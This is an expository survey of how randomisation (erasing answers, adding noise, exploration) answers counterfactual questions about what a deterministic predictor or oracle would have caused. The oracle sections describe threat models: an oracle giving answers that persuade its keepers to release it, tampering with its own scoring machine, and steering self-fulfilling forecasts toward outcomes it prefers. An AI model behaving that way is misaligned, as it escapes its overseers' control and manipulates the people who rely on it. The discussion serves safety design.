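# Randomness as a substitute for counterfactuals about a predictor's own answer

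## What is wrong with asking what a fixed program would have said instead?

A deterministic predictor is a computer program whose code and input together fix its output. Many forecasting systems work like this, and the people who build or rely on them often want to know what would have happened if the program had returned a different answer, or if nobody had seen its answer. Both are questions about self-counterfactuals. They are hard to answer because a fixed program has only one output for a given input, so imagining another contradicts the program itself. One family of techniques addresses this by adding randomness. Designers hide some answers at random, add random noise to what they publish, or make a program occasionally act at random, and then observe what follows. These techniques come from AI safety, causal inference (the study of how to learn causes and effects from data) and decision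 theory (the study of how an agent ought to choose).

### One forecast, two questions

Suppose a program forecasts a company's profit and the owners publish the forecast. Investors and customers act on it, so the forecast affects the profit it is about. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) simulates this with 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, company number *i* earns 26 − *i*, so company 20 earns 6. Once a forecast is published, a company earns 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If the program returns 6 for company 20 and the owners publish it, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. Publishing 9 would give a profit of 9.6, and publishing zero would give 4.2, which is less than the company earns with no forecast. The only forecast that would come true is 10.5.

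Machine learning researchers call a forecast a performative prediction when people act on it and their actions change the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), gives everyday examples. A navigation system names the fastest road out of a concert, the crowd takes that road, and it jams. A bank's model rates a borrower as risky, so the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Some American school districts predict which pupils will fail to graduate, then spend money on those pupils, hoping to make the prediction false.

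The owners of the profit forecaster, having published 6 and seen 7.8, can ask two questions. The no-reader question is what the company would have earned if nobody had read the forecast. The answer is 6, which is the baseline without the program's influence. The other-answer question is what the company would have earned if people had read a different forecast, say 9. The answer is 9.6. The owners need to know the effect of publishing one number instead of another before they replace the program with a new version.

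Both answers are easy to find here because Armstrong and O'Rourke wrote the rule themselves. An ordinary observer does not know the 70 or the 60 per cent. She sees only a forecast of 6 and a profit of 7.8, and she would see the same two numbers if forecasts had no effect and company 20 earned 7.8 whatever anybody published. More data on the same input would not help her, because the program returns 6 every time.

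### Conditioning on what never happens

The natural first move is to ask for a conditional probability: how likely is a given profit, given that the program returned 9? The probability of *B* given *A* is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of *A*:

P(*B* | *A*) = P(*B* and *A*) / P(*A*).

If the program is certain to return 6, then "the program returned 9" has probability zero, and so does any combination of events that includes it. Any probability conditional on the program returning 9 is therefore 0/0, which is undefined. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this division by zero for an agent that knows its own code and tries to compare its possible actions. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) raises the same difficulty for any deterministic procedure in a deterministic world.

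The no-reader question also involves an event of probability zero if the owners publish every forecast without fail. But that event is logically possible, because the website could have gone down that morning even though it never did.

Someone who has not yet run the program can give 9 a probability of, say, ten per cent, and then the fraction has a value. But that value mixes the effect of publishing 9 with what the 9 reveals about the company. If she learns that the program returned 9, she will conclude that the company is probably healthier than she had thought, because the program computed the 9 from the company's accounts. Soares and Fallenstein give a more extreme example, in which an agent is almost certain to take a poor option and will take the best one only if a cosmic ray strikes its circuits. A calculation that conditions on the agent taking the best option therefore assumes that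 its circuits are damaged and counts the damage against that option, so the poor option can score higher. A positive probability is not enough by itself, because the usefulness of the result depends heavily on where that probability comes from.

### From a false supposition, anything

Using deduction instead of probability doesn't help, because the code and the input already prove that the program returns 6. Adding the premise that it returns 9 creates a contradiction, and contradictory premises prove everything. For example, since the program returns 6, either the program returns 6 or the company goes bankrupt. But by supposition the program returns 9, so it does not return 6. Hence the company goes bankrupt. The same steps would prove that its profit doubles. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. Relatedly, formal logic counts an "if … then" sentence as true whenever the "if"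 part is false.

Soares and Fallenstein show how this affects a method for choosing actions. The method goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, searches for a proof that some action leads to each one, and recommends the first action for which it finds a proof. They apply it to a program that can only return "Low", in a setting where High would earn 3, Med 2 and Low 1. The program provably does not return Med, so "if it returns Med, it earns 3" is a theorem. If the method happens to check Med before High, it recommends Med, even though Med would earn only 2.

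### The five-and-ten problem

In that example, the faulty advice concerns a program that was never going to follow it. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that reasons about itself and acts on a faulty proof. The agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and only the money matters. The world is a one-line program that pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent's program contains its own full code and the world's. It searches for a long time for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take 5 I get *x*, and if I take 10 I get *y*", with *x* and *y* drawn from 0, 5 and 10. If it finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the 5. If the search fails, it takes the 10.

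Given enough time, the search succeeds and the agent takes the five dollars, even though ten are worth more. Suppose there is a proof of the sentence "if I take 5 I get 5, and if I take 10 I get 0". The agent finds the proof and, as its code dictates, takes the 5. It gets 5, so the first half of the sentence is true. It does not take the 10, so the second half is true because its "if" part is false. A proof of the sentence would therefore make the sentence true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, the sentence is therefore provable.

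Every step in this proof is valid. "If I take 10 I get 0" is true in the logician's sense, because the agent does not take the 10. The agent goes wrong by using that sentence as a guide to what *would* happen, and it never discovers the mistake because it never takes the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof. They admit that their example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the 5 if it finds a proof and takes the 10 only by default. An agent that looks for any proof about the payoffs, shortest first, and takes whichever bill comes out better will choose correctly in this simple world. But if the world is a program that pays the same and is harder to analyse, the proof of the real payoffs gets longer while the spurious one stays short. An agent that is only 95 per cent sure of facing this choice has the same problem, because it can run the same argument on the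 assumption that it does face it.

### Counterfactuals and counterpossibles

People often ask what would have happened, and this doesn't lead them to prove nonsense. Philosophers have a standard account of how such questions work. A counterfactual is a sentence such as "if cats were able to talk, they would complain a lot" (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). According to the account, which goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, a counterfactual is true if its second part holds in the possible worlds most like ours among those where its first part holds. This works well for "If the website had gone down that morning, company 20 would have earned 6", because there are many possible worlds where the website went down, and one can ask what investors do in the ones most like ours.

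What a program returns on an input is a matter of mathematics, like the sum of two numbers, so if this program returns something other than 9 on this input, there are no possible worlds where it returns 9. A conditional that begins "If this program had returned 9 on this input" is therefore a counterpossible, meaning that its supposition contradicts logic or mathematics. (Philosophers often use the word more widely, for suppositions that could not have been true in any sense.) The orthodox view is that every counterpossible is true, and Williamson defends it in *Counterpossibles*. He argues that the truth of a counterfactual should depend only on the worlds where its first part holds and on which of those also satisfy its second part. An impossible first part holds in no worlds, so counterpossibles must be either all true or all false. "If *A* were so, *A* would be so" is plainly true even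 for an impossible *A*, so they are all true. He compares them with "every golden mountain is a valley", which is true because there are no golden mountains.

Many philosophers find this hard to accept. The stock example is the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square equal in area to a given circle with ruler and compass, which is impossible. It seems true that if he had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and false that they would have. Williamson attributes this impression to a rule of thumb that is usually reliable but fails here. His opponents add impossible worlds to the possible ones, so that some counterpossibles can be false. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) also sorts the impossible worlds into layers. In its example, if gold had atomic number 50, it would still be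 a metal. The supposition breaks the laws of what gold is, but we can still use ordinary logic to reason about it. Outright contradictions are assigned to a separate region of worlds where logic places no constraint on which sentences hold.

Neither view helps the owners of the forecaster much. If Williamson is right, "had the program returned 9, the profit would have been 9.6" is true, but so is the same sentence with a profit of zero. If Huang and Wen are right, a program that returns 9 when its code, its input and the rules of computation yield 6 should be treated like a contradiction, and whoever builds the model decides what follows from it.

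Some related suppositions are possible. A typist could have printed 9 instead of 6, or the owners could have installed another program that returns 9. Demski and Garrabrant observe that it is easy to imagine a different agent in the same place when we look at a problem from outside, because we have already divided the world into an agent and everything else. That division is often harmless for the owners, but they still have to say which other program they mean, because countless programs return 9 for company 20. Some are more optimistic about every company and some have a bug that affects just one, and investors who know the difference will react to them differently.

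### Letting the alternative happen

All the techniques remedy this by giving the alternative a positive probability, letting it occur some of the time, and recording what follows. The probability is a frequency in the world, produced by a device that the designer controls, rather than somebody's doubt about what the program will do. The denominator in the fraction above is then no longer zero, and there are real cases to average over. A coin toss has nothing to do with the company's accounts, so a 9 produced by a coin is not evidence about the company's health, which avoids the problem that the cosmic ray illustrated. Statisticians use the term "overlap" for the requirement that every answer one wants to learn about must have some chance of occurring in every relevant situation.

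Random erasure addresses the question of what would happen if nobody read the forecast. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. The program is rewarded only in those cases, so its best answer is the profit expected when nobody reads the forecast.

Randomising a predictor's answers is a way to study what would have happened if it had given a different answer. The predictor's owners add noise to the forecast before they publish it and record the published number. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove that data from a deterministic predictor cannot in general separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of the facts it was based on, and that suitable randomness in the forecast makes this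 possible.

Epsilon-exploration addresses the same kind of question about an agent's own actions, namely what would have happened if it had acted differently. With a small fixed probability, epsilon, the agent takes a random action regardless of what it would otherwise have chosen. If it picks up the ten-dollar bill one time in a hundred, it will actually get ten dollars on those occasions.

In temperature sampling, a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and then draws from those probabilities. A number called the temperature sets how widely the draw spreads. At zero, the model takes the most likely token every time. At higher settings, the same question can yield different answers on different runs. Repeated runs therefore show what else the model might have said, but to learn what readers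 would have done with those answers, somebody would have to publish them and keep track.

Randomness seems to turn the counterpossible back into an ordinary counterfactual. If a coin decides between 6 and 9, then "what if the program had returned 9?" becomes "what if the coin had landed the other way?", which was possible. But software usually gets its randomness from a pseudorandom generator, which computes all its numbers from a starting value, the seed. Code, input and seed together fix the output, so if the program returns 6 with a given seed, returning 9 with that seed is as impossible as before. A physical coin avoids this, although on any given day it too has landed only one way. The same problem also arises for the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each output in each situation. If a program returns 6 nine times in ten and 9 otherwise, that rule is written into its code,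 and investors may know the rule and respond to it. Asking what they would have done under a different rule raises the original problem again, because the code fixes the rule.

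## How does erasing some answers at random work?

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed random erasure as a safety measure for oracles, which are AI systems confined to answering questions. An oracle can still affect the world because people act on its answers, and a capable enough oracle might find an answer that persuades its keepers to release it. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst case, in which at least one possible answer leads to release and release brings the largest reward available. Reward here is a number that training pushes the system to maximize. An oracle in this position will give an answer that frees it, whatever the question.

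The keepers switch the counterfactual oracle off after a small random share of its answers and destroy those answers unread. The oracle can earn a reward only on that share. Doing this after every answer would be safe but useless, since nobody would learn anything and training would not favour true answers over false ones.

### The erasure event and the reward

Suppose the owners of company 20 ask an oracle for next year's profit. Call the profit *F* and the oracle's answer *o*. With a small probability, say one in a hundred, a random device triggers the erasure event, *E*, and nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores *o*, waits for the company's accounts, compares *o* with *F* and issues the reward. Otherwise, the owners shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer, so the oracle can gain nothing from their reaction.

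In symbols, the reward is

R = I_E × S(*F*, *o*).

I_E equals 1 if the erasure event occurs and 0 if it does not. S is a proper scoring rule, a formula that on average gives the highest score to an answer equal to the expected value of *F*. The best-known example is the negative squared error, −(*F* − *o*)². If a company has a 60 per cent chance of earning 2 and a 40 per cent chance of earning 12, its expected profit is 6. An answer of 6 has an average squared error of 24, against 40 for an answer of 2 and 60 for an answer of 12. If S instead penalised the absolute difference between answer and profit, the best answer would be 2, with an average difference of 4, against 4.8 for an answer of 6.

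The oracle earns nothing when people read its answer, so its expected reward is

P(*E*) × (the expected value of S(*F*, *o*) given *E*).

The answer has no effect on P(*E*), because a random device sets it. That leaves the second factor, and since S is a proper scoring rule, the best answer is the expected profit given *E*. In general, expected profit could itself depend on the answer. But nobody reads the answer when *E* occurs, so E(*F* | *E*, *o*) = E(*F* | *E*) for every *o*, and the best answer is

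*o* = E(*F* | *E*).

Conditioning on a fixed program returning 9 led to 0/0. Erasure happens one time in a hundred, so the expectation conditional on it is defined. The random device is also independent of the company's finances, so the erased cases are not unusually good or bad years.

Scoring three possible answers for company 20 is the easiest way to see what erasure changes. The company earns 6 without a forecast, and 4.2 plus 60 per cent of the forecast with one.

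| Answer | Profit if nobody reads it | Squared error | Profit if people read it | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 7.8 | 3.24 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 9.6 | 0.36 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 20.25 | 10.5 | 0 |

The counterfactual oracle does best with 6. If the owners scored published answers instead, training would push the oracle towards 10.5, the forecast that makes itself true. An inflated profit forecast may do little harm, but *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives a more harmful example, in which a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week and the prediction scares off its investors. The paper treats erasure as a coin toss between two modes and draws a causal diagram of each, with arrows from causes to effects. In read mode the reward is always zero, so there is no arrow from the state of the world to the reward. In reward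 mode nobody reads the answer, so there is no arrow from the answer to the state of the world. The oracle therefore can't raise its reward by changing the world in either mode.

This design works only for questions whose answers a machine can score without human help. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if somebody tries the treatment when an erasure occurs. The owners can ask several questions at once and add up the scores, but after an erasure they must not ask a second oracle the same question, because they would then act on that oracle's answer.

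### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to forecast the profits of their 26 fictional companies. Its input was a list of 26 numbers, with a one in the company's position and zeros elsewhere. The network learned only from erased episodes. As these accumulated, its mean squared error fell to zero on erased cases but not on published ones.

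A fully trained network returns each company's baseline, but under the simulation's rule, a company earns 1.3 times its baseline when the owners publish that baseline as the forecast. The forecast is therefore too low by 30 per cent of the baseline. The shortfall is 1.8 for company 20, 7.5 for company 1 and zero for company 26, whose baseline is zero. The squared error averages about 19 over all the companies. Further training cannot reduce it, because the network is learning what companies earn without a published forecast.

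This experiment is weak evidence about real oracles because the task amounts to memorising 26 numbers, the authors wrote the rule that links forecasts to profits, and a network this simple could not manipulate anybody. It does confirm that the influence of the published answers need not affect what a network learns from the unpublished ones.

The trained oracle therefore answers the no-reader question. Since erasure and publication both happen, the owners of company 20 can also subtract one outcome from the other and conclude that publishing 6 added 1.8 to the profit compared with publishing nothing.

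The published forecasts and profits still don't show what publishing 9 would have done. Once the network has finished learning, every published forecast equals the company's baseline, so every company earns 1.3 times its baseline. That fits the true rule, in which profit is 70 per cent of the baseline plus 60 per cent of the forecast. It fits 130 and 0 per cent equally well, or 30 and 100. Under those rules, publishing 9 would lead to a profit of 7.8 or 10.8 instead of 9.6.

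### The same idea in ordinary machine learning

Erasure looks less strange when compared with the usual way of training a model, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano does in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, a note on the website Arbital. Normally people collect examples, label them with the right answers, train a model and then use it. The world may then change, or the examples may contain accidental patterns that do not hold in practice. Under counterfactual oversight, people keep labelling a small random subset of the real cases while the system is in use, and they pick the subset only after the system has produced its output.

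If the system cannot predict which cases people will pick, the cases it learns from cannot differ noticeably from the cases where people use its output, so a system that does well on the labelled cases must also do well on the rest. Unpredictability is essential because an oracle that could foresee erasures would lose nothing by answering arbitrarily whenever its answer was not going to be erased. Christiano thinks the full precaution is excessive for most present purposes, and he would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose their training cases. He values the method mainly because it should still work with much more powerful systems.

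The guarantee covers the cases that reach the system and what the system does with them. Outcomes can still differ, because published forecasts change profits.

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, the computer scientist Wei Dai interprets an erasure event as selecting the current episode for training. Supervised learning means training on questions paired with correct answers, and "online" means that training continues during use. Whoever produces the correct answer may look at the question but must not see the oracle's output, because the output could influence the answer it is supposed to match.

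Dai disputes that this makes an oracle safe. The oracle may perform badly while it is still adjusting to a changed world. A hostile government or AI system might someday control the scoring, and an oracle accurate enough to predict this would score best by giving the answers that the hostile party rewards. Dai had also written that an oracle could not tamper with its own score if a secure machine measured only the distance between two numbers. He changed his mind after a discussion with readers, one of whom, Alex Turner, pointed out that the scoring machine is a physical object in the same world as the oracle. A program that minimises its true error and one that minimises whatever number the machine prints behave identically in every training case without tampering, so the training record cannot be used to tell which is which. Even a program that minimises its true error might do so by changing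 the outcome. The step from E(*F* | *E*, *o*) to E(*F* | *E*) therefore depends on an assumption about the equipment as well as about readers, and it fails if an unread answer can affect the outcome by any route.

Christiano had also asked whether the design needed a reward at all. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that a plain sequence predictor is enough. Such a program receives a record of past observations and predicts the next one. Whenever an erasure occurs, a special marker goes into the record. The owners always have the program predict as though the marker came next, even on days when they intend to read the prediction. Armstrong requires that, given the history and the marker, the probability of each possible next observation does not depend on what the program predicts.

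He finds the result easier to interpret than an ordinary prediction that people will read. An ordinary predictor has to output a number that comes true once people have read it, which is hard to guess without knowing the world very well. The counterfactual prediction is not defined in terms of its own effect on readers. The owners can also run the program with and without the marker to see how much the forecast depends on its own influence. For company 20, a perfect predictor would return 6 with the marker and 10.5 without it.

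### Patients without a score

Hospitals have a similar problem with risk scores, which estimate a patient's chance of an illness and help doctors decide whom to treat. Populations change, so the scores need updating, and the obvious method is to refit them to recent patients. But the old score has already affected what happened to those patients. QRISK3, for example, estimates the risk of blocked blood vessels from facts such as age and blood pressure. Patients with high scores get drugs that lower their blood pressure, and fewer of them fall ill. High blood pressure then looks less dangerous in the new data than it is, and a refitted score would underestimate the risk for the patients who need the drugs.

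Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating*, propose withholding the score for some randomly chosen patients and fitting the next version of the model to them. They distinguish *f*, a patient's risk when doctors have no score, from *g*, the risk when doctors use one. Refitting to recent patients estimates *g*, while fitting to the held-out patients estimates *f*, which corresponds to the oracle's expected value given *E*. Their main example is the ASPRE score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors do not give it to everybody. Nobody would calculate an ASPRE score at the first scan for women in the hold-out set, and doctors would treat them according to best practice without it. Some of these women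 would still get aspirin, so *f* is the risk under ordinary care without a score, not the risk without treatment.

The hospital has to choose these patients at random and in advance. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against using patients who received a score but no treatment, because that group would include many patients the score had marked as low-risk.

When a profit forecast is erased, the owners lose one forecast, but women in the hold-out set get a less accurate allocation of aspirin and therefore a higher risk of pre-eclampsia. If the hold-out set is too small, the next score will be poor, which harms everyone else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total harm can be kept from growing faster than *N*^(2/3) for a population of size *N*, so a population a thousand times larger has roughly a hundred times the harm. The proof assumes, among other things, that risks change gradually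 and that the error of a fitted score shrinks steadily as the number of patients grows. By contrast, a method that leaves a lasting bias in the score does some harm per patient, however large the population.

Their paper also explains why a doctor might not want a score that correctly predicts its own effects, the clinical equivalent of the 10.5 forecast. A doctor deciding whether to add a treatment needs to know the patient's risk without it. Suppose a patient has a 50 per cent risk if untreated and a 10 per cent risk under full treatment, and doctors treat in proportion to the assessed risk. The self-consistent score might be 30 per cent. Doctors would then give a milder treatment than the untreated risk calls for, and the patient's risk would be 30 per cent. The score would be accurate, but the patient would be worse off than necessary.

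*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that whether a hospital may withhold scores depends on the setting. Better scores for other patients may not justify withholding, particularly without informed consent, and it must not expose anyone to an unacceptable risk. But keeping an outdated score or refitting it naively also harms patients. The paper adds that if hospitals do not record what doctors did in response to the scores, hold-out sets may be the only workable way to update the scores.

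Where such records exist, it may also be possible to forecast the outcome separately for each action people might take, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) recommends. In a simplified example about Covid-19, a government acts if the forecast probability of an outbreak exceeds one half, and an outbreak happens exactly when the government does not act. No single forecast can be right, because a high one prevents the outbreak and a low one allows it. The pair of forecasts "outbreak if you do nothing, no outbreak if you act" is right whatever the government does. Everyone can still get a forecast with this method, but it requires that the forecast affect the outcome only through the listed actions. Somebody also still has to learn what each action does.

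### Erasing the answer only in a model

People can't use an answer that has been erased, so some designers put the erasures into the oracle's model of the world instead. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle with a model of an imaginary world where people always see a blank screen. The oracle computes the answer that best predicts events in that world, then always shows it to people in the real world.

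The drawback, as Holtman points out, is that the oracle must predict how people behave after a blank screen, but its records contain no blank screens. He describes Armstrong and O'Rourke's real erasures as a special kind of exploration that supplies the missing data. He also suggests an easier source, since at some point people will have asked a different question whose answer revealed nothing about the present one. If the owners asked only about company 7 last year, and that forecast had no effect on company 20, last year's records show what company 20 earns without a forecast about it.

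*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws the counterfactual oracle as a twin diagram, with two copies of the world. People read the answer in one copy, and the reward depends only on the other, where nobody reads it. The diagram shows that the oracle cannot increase its reward by changing the actual world. It specifies what the reward should depend on but not how to compute it. For a concrete training procedure, Everitt and colleagues refer to the coin toss between read mode and reward mode.

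Users can also put the supposition into the question. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a plan by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI", which would estimate probabilities and have no goals of its own. Users could ask it how likely an event is, assuming that its output is deleted or has no influence. A second copy of the system could then estimate what would happen if somebody revealed the answer. The paper warns that the conditional probability is undefined if the assumption contradicts the training data, which is the division by zero again. A system that has learned that people always read its answers gives the assumption a probability of zero. Occasionally erasing answers for real would prevent this, but it has a drawback that Holtman's design avoids.

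*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a similar approach, in which a predictive model describes a world where nobody sees its predictions. The authors think this would greatly reduce the risk of self-fulfilling forecasts, though they would also want that world to contain no other powerful AI systems whose predictions people might read instead.

### Once somebody has read the answer

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to questions that include the premise "assuming I never learn this answer". Anyone who asks an oracle a question intends to read the answer, so the premise will be false. If the outcome depends on what the asker believes, the oracle has described a situation she is not in. The objection also applies to Armstrong's sequence predictor, because its owners give it an erasure marker even on ordinary days, when nothing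 has been erased.

The best reply is that a conditional can be true even when its first part is false. "If the website had gone down, company 20 would have earned 6" can be true on a day when the website works, and the oracle's 6 is an answer of that form. Real erasures also provide evidence for such an answer, because the random device could have erased today's answer, it did erase others, and the owners know what happened then. They would be wrong to treat 6 as a forecast of what the company will earn after they publish it, but the derivation doesn't imply that it is one. The reply is weaker for a system that never hides an answer, because its answers about what would happen if they went unread rest entirely on its model.

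People sometimes want to know what would happen if no one read the prediction. Doctors need to know the risk without the score to decide how to use the score. Holtman similarly points out that people who ask an oracle to identify future dangers hope to prevent them, so they want predictions that will turn out false once people act on them.

But Heitzig is right that people often want to know what will happen once the forecast has been read. He imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed and whose investors will read the answer. A more confident answer attracts more money and effort. Erased forecasts cannot directly tell her what her chances are after everyone has read the forecast, however many there are. Correcting the forecast afterwards does not solve the problem either, because publishing the correction changes the outcome again. If the owners of company 20 replace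 6 with the observed 7.8 and publish that, the profit becomes 8.88. If they publish 8.88, it becomes 9.528, and so on towards 10.5.

For company 20 this process has a single end point. In Heitzig's example the founder's chances have three self-consistent values, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, each of which comes true if the oracle announces it. An oracle that chose among them would be choosing the founder's chances, and Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to favour outcomes it prefers. He would have the oracle instead report a range set by a rule that leaves it no choice. If a more optimistic forecast never makes the outcome worse, and people do not react to a range more extremely than to the individual numbers in it, the range runs from the outcome with no information to the value that repeated correction would reach. For company 20, the rule would give a range from 6 to 10.5, with the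 erasure answer at one end.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also drops the assumption that nobody reads the answer. Its predictor estimates what would happen if somebody set the published answer to a given value, and training never rewards it for the consequences of publication. If several answers would come true if published, separate code chooses among them by written rules that people can inspect.

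Both proposals depend on knowing how people would react to unpublished answers. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, because an oracle observes an outcome only for the report it actually makes. Random erasure also shows what happens when the oracle makes no report. For company 20, that outcome is a profit of 6, the lower end of his range.

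## What does randomising the answer itself reveal?

Random erasure cannot show what company 20 would earn if the owners published 9 instead of 6. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no influence on events, from public ones, which can change them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction* that the effect of a public prediction can be observed only after it is made. The owners therefore have to publish numbers other than 6 some of the time, most simply by adding random noise to the forecast.

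### A causal model of a published forecast

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use three quantities. The features, *x*, are the facts that the program reads, such as a company's accounts. The prediction, *q*, is the number that the owners publish, and the outcome, *y*, is what happens afterwards. The features affect the outcome directly, because a healthy company earns more. They also affect it through the prediction, because investors react to the forecast that the program computes from them. For company 20, the direct part is 70 per cent of the baseline, and the part that comes through the prediction is 60 per cent of the forecast.

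The owners want to know

E[*Y* | *X* = *x*, do(prediction = *q*)].

This is the expected outcome for cases with features *x* if somebody set the published prediction to *q*. The "do" means that an outside intervention overrides the program's answer and leaves the features unchanged. The expression makes sense even if the program never returns *q*, because it requires only that somebody publish *q*. Owners who know its value for every *x* and *q* can judge a replacement program before launching it, by working out what it would publish for each company and looking up the expected profit.

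A model that ignores the influence of forecasts, trained on years when the owners published baselines, predicts that company 20 will earn 7.8 whatever they publish. Once a new program publishes 9, the model is wrong by 1.8, which is 0.6 times the difference between the old forecast of 6 and the new one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove the general result for outcomes that rise linearly with the prediction. For squared error, the extra loss is the square of the prediction's influence times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions.

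### A fixed program hides its own effect

One remedy is to record the published predictions and use them as an input alongside the features, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call "predicting from predictions". This fails if the program is deterministic, for example if the true rule is *y* = *x* + 0.5*q* and the program always publishes *q* = 2*x*.

| Features *x* | Published *q* | Outcome *y* |
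|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |

The true rule fits this table, but so do *y* = 2*x*, in which the prediction has no effect, and *y* = *q*, in which only the prediction matters. The three rules give different outcomes only in cases that never occur. If a new program published 0 when *x* is 2, the outcome would be 2 under the true rule, 4 under *y* = 2*x* and 0 under *y* = *q*.

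Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that every deterministic predictor has this problem unless the analyst can assume more about the shape of the relationships. Their proof takes the true function of *x* and *q* and replaces *q* with the program's answer for *x*. The resulting function ignores the published prediction, yet it matches every record because the program never published anything else. The two functions give different results when another program publishes a different number. Statisticians say that the effect is not identified, meaning that two explanations can fit all the data the system could ever produce and still imply different effects.

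A perfect record of accuracy does not help either. If the owners published 10.5 for company 20 every year, the company would earn 10.5 every year, and the owners would never see an error that prompted them to try another number. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model "performatively stable" if it fits the data produced by its own use as well as any alternative would. Another model might do much better once people reacted to it, but data from a stable model generally do not show that.

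### Adding noise

Now suppose that the owners publish *q* = 2*x* + *n*, where *n* is a random number that has nothing to do with the company. Under the true rule the outcome is

*y* = *x* + 0.5(2*x* + *n*) = 2*x* + 0.5*n*.

When *x* is 1 and the noise is +1, the owners publish 3 and the outcome is 2.5. When the noise is −1, they publish 1 and the outcome is 1.5. The rule *y* = 2*x* wrongly gives 2 both times, and *y* = *q* wrongly gives 3 and 1. The outcome changes by 1 when the forecast changes by 2, so each unit of forecast adds 0.5 to the outcome.

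In general, the overlap described at the start must hold between the two programs, meaning that for every *x*, the program in use must have a positive probability of publishing whatever the new program might publish. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this condition is enough to identify the effect of the new program's predictions. They point out that some organisations already add suitable noise to protect the people whose data they use. This practice, called differential privacy, often uses noise from the Laplace distribution, which can in principle produce any number. Noise with a limited range identifies the effect only of programs whose predictions stay close to the current ones.

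A positive probability may still be too small to be useful. If the program returns 6 and the owners add Laplace noise with a scale of 0.5, the published number will reach 9 about once in 800 forecasts. Until then, the owners must use outcomes for numbers near 6 to estimate what would happen if they published 9, assuming that investors' response grows in proportion to the change in the published number.

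### A test on census data

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the method on 195,665 records from a 2018 census survey of people in California. They kept the real facts about each person, such as age, occupation and education, but simulated the outcomes. Each outcome was a weighted sum of those facts, plus *α* times a prediction of the person's income, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The number *α* sets how strongly predictions influence outcomes. The predictions in the training data came from a model fitted to the real incomes. Those in the test data came from a model fitted to incomes shuffled among the people, so the test resembled launching a very different program. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with different random seeds.

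When the first program was deterministic, recording its predictions increased the error on the test data. The predictions were almost identical to the weighted sum of the facts, so the learning algorithm fitted the outcome as (1 + *α*) times the prediction. On the test data, this rule was wrong by the full difference between the two programs' predictions, however small *α* was. A model that did not use the predictions was wrong by only *α* times that difference, which is half as much when *α* is 0.5.

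Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the training predictions reversed the result. The model that used the predictions now did as well on the test data as a model trained on the second program's own data. The researchers also varied the amount of noise with *α* fixed at 0.5, and a small amount was enough. This is because the uncertainty in the estimated effect is roughly the random variation in the outcome, divided by the standard deviation of the noise and by the square root of the number of records. With nearly 200,000 records and a noise level of 1, that is about 0.002. With a tenth of the noise it is about 0.02, which is still small compared with an effect of 0.5.

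In a smaller experiment with 5,000 records, the errors grew and became more variable as the second program's predictions moved further from the first's, because the noise seldom produced predictions that far away. In all these experiments, the outcomes followed a rule of the same form as the model used to learn it. The results therefore confirm that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they do not show how people react to predictions of their income.

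### When a deterministic program is enough

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also describe two kinds of deterministic program whose effect an analyst can recover. In both cases, recovering the effect requires the predictions to have a shape that the direct influence of the features could not have produced.

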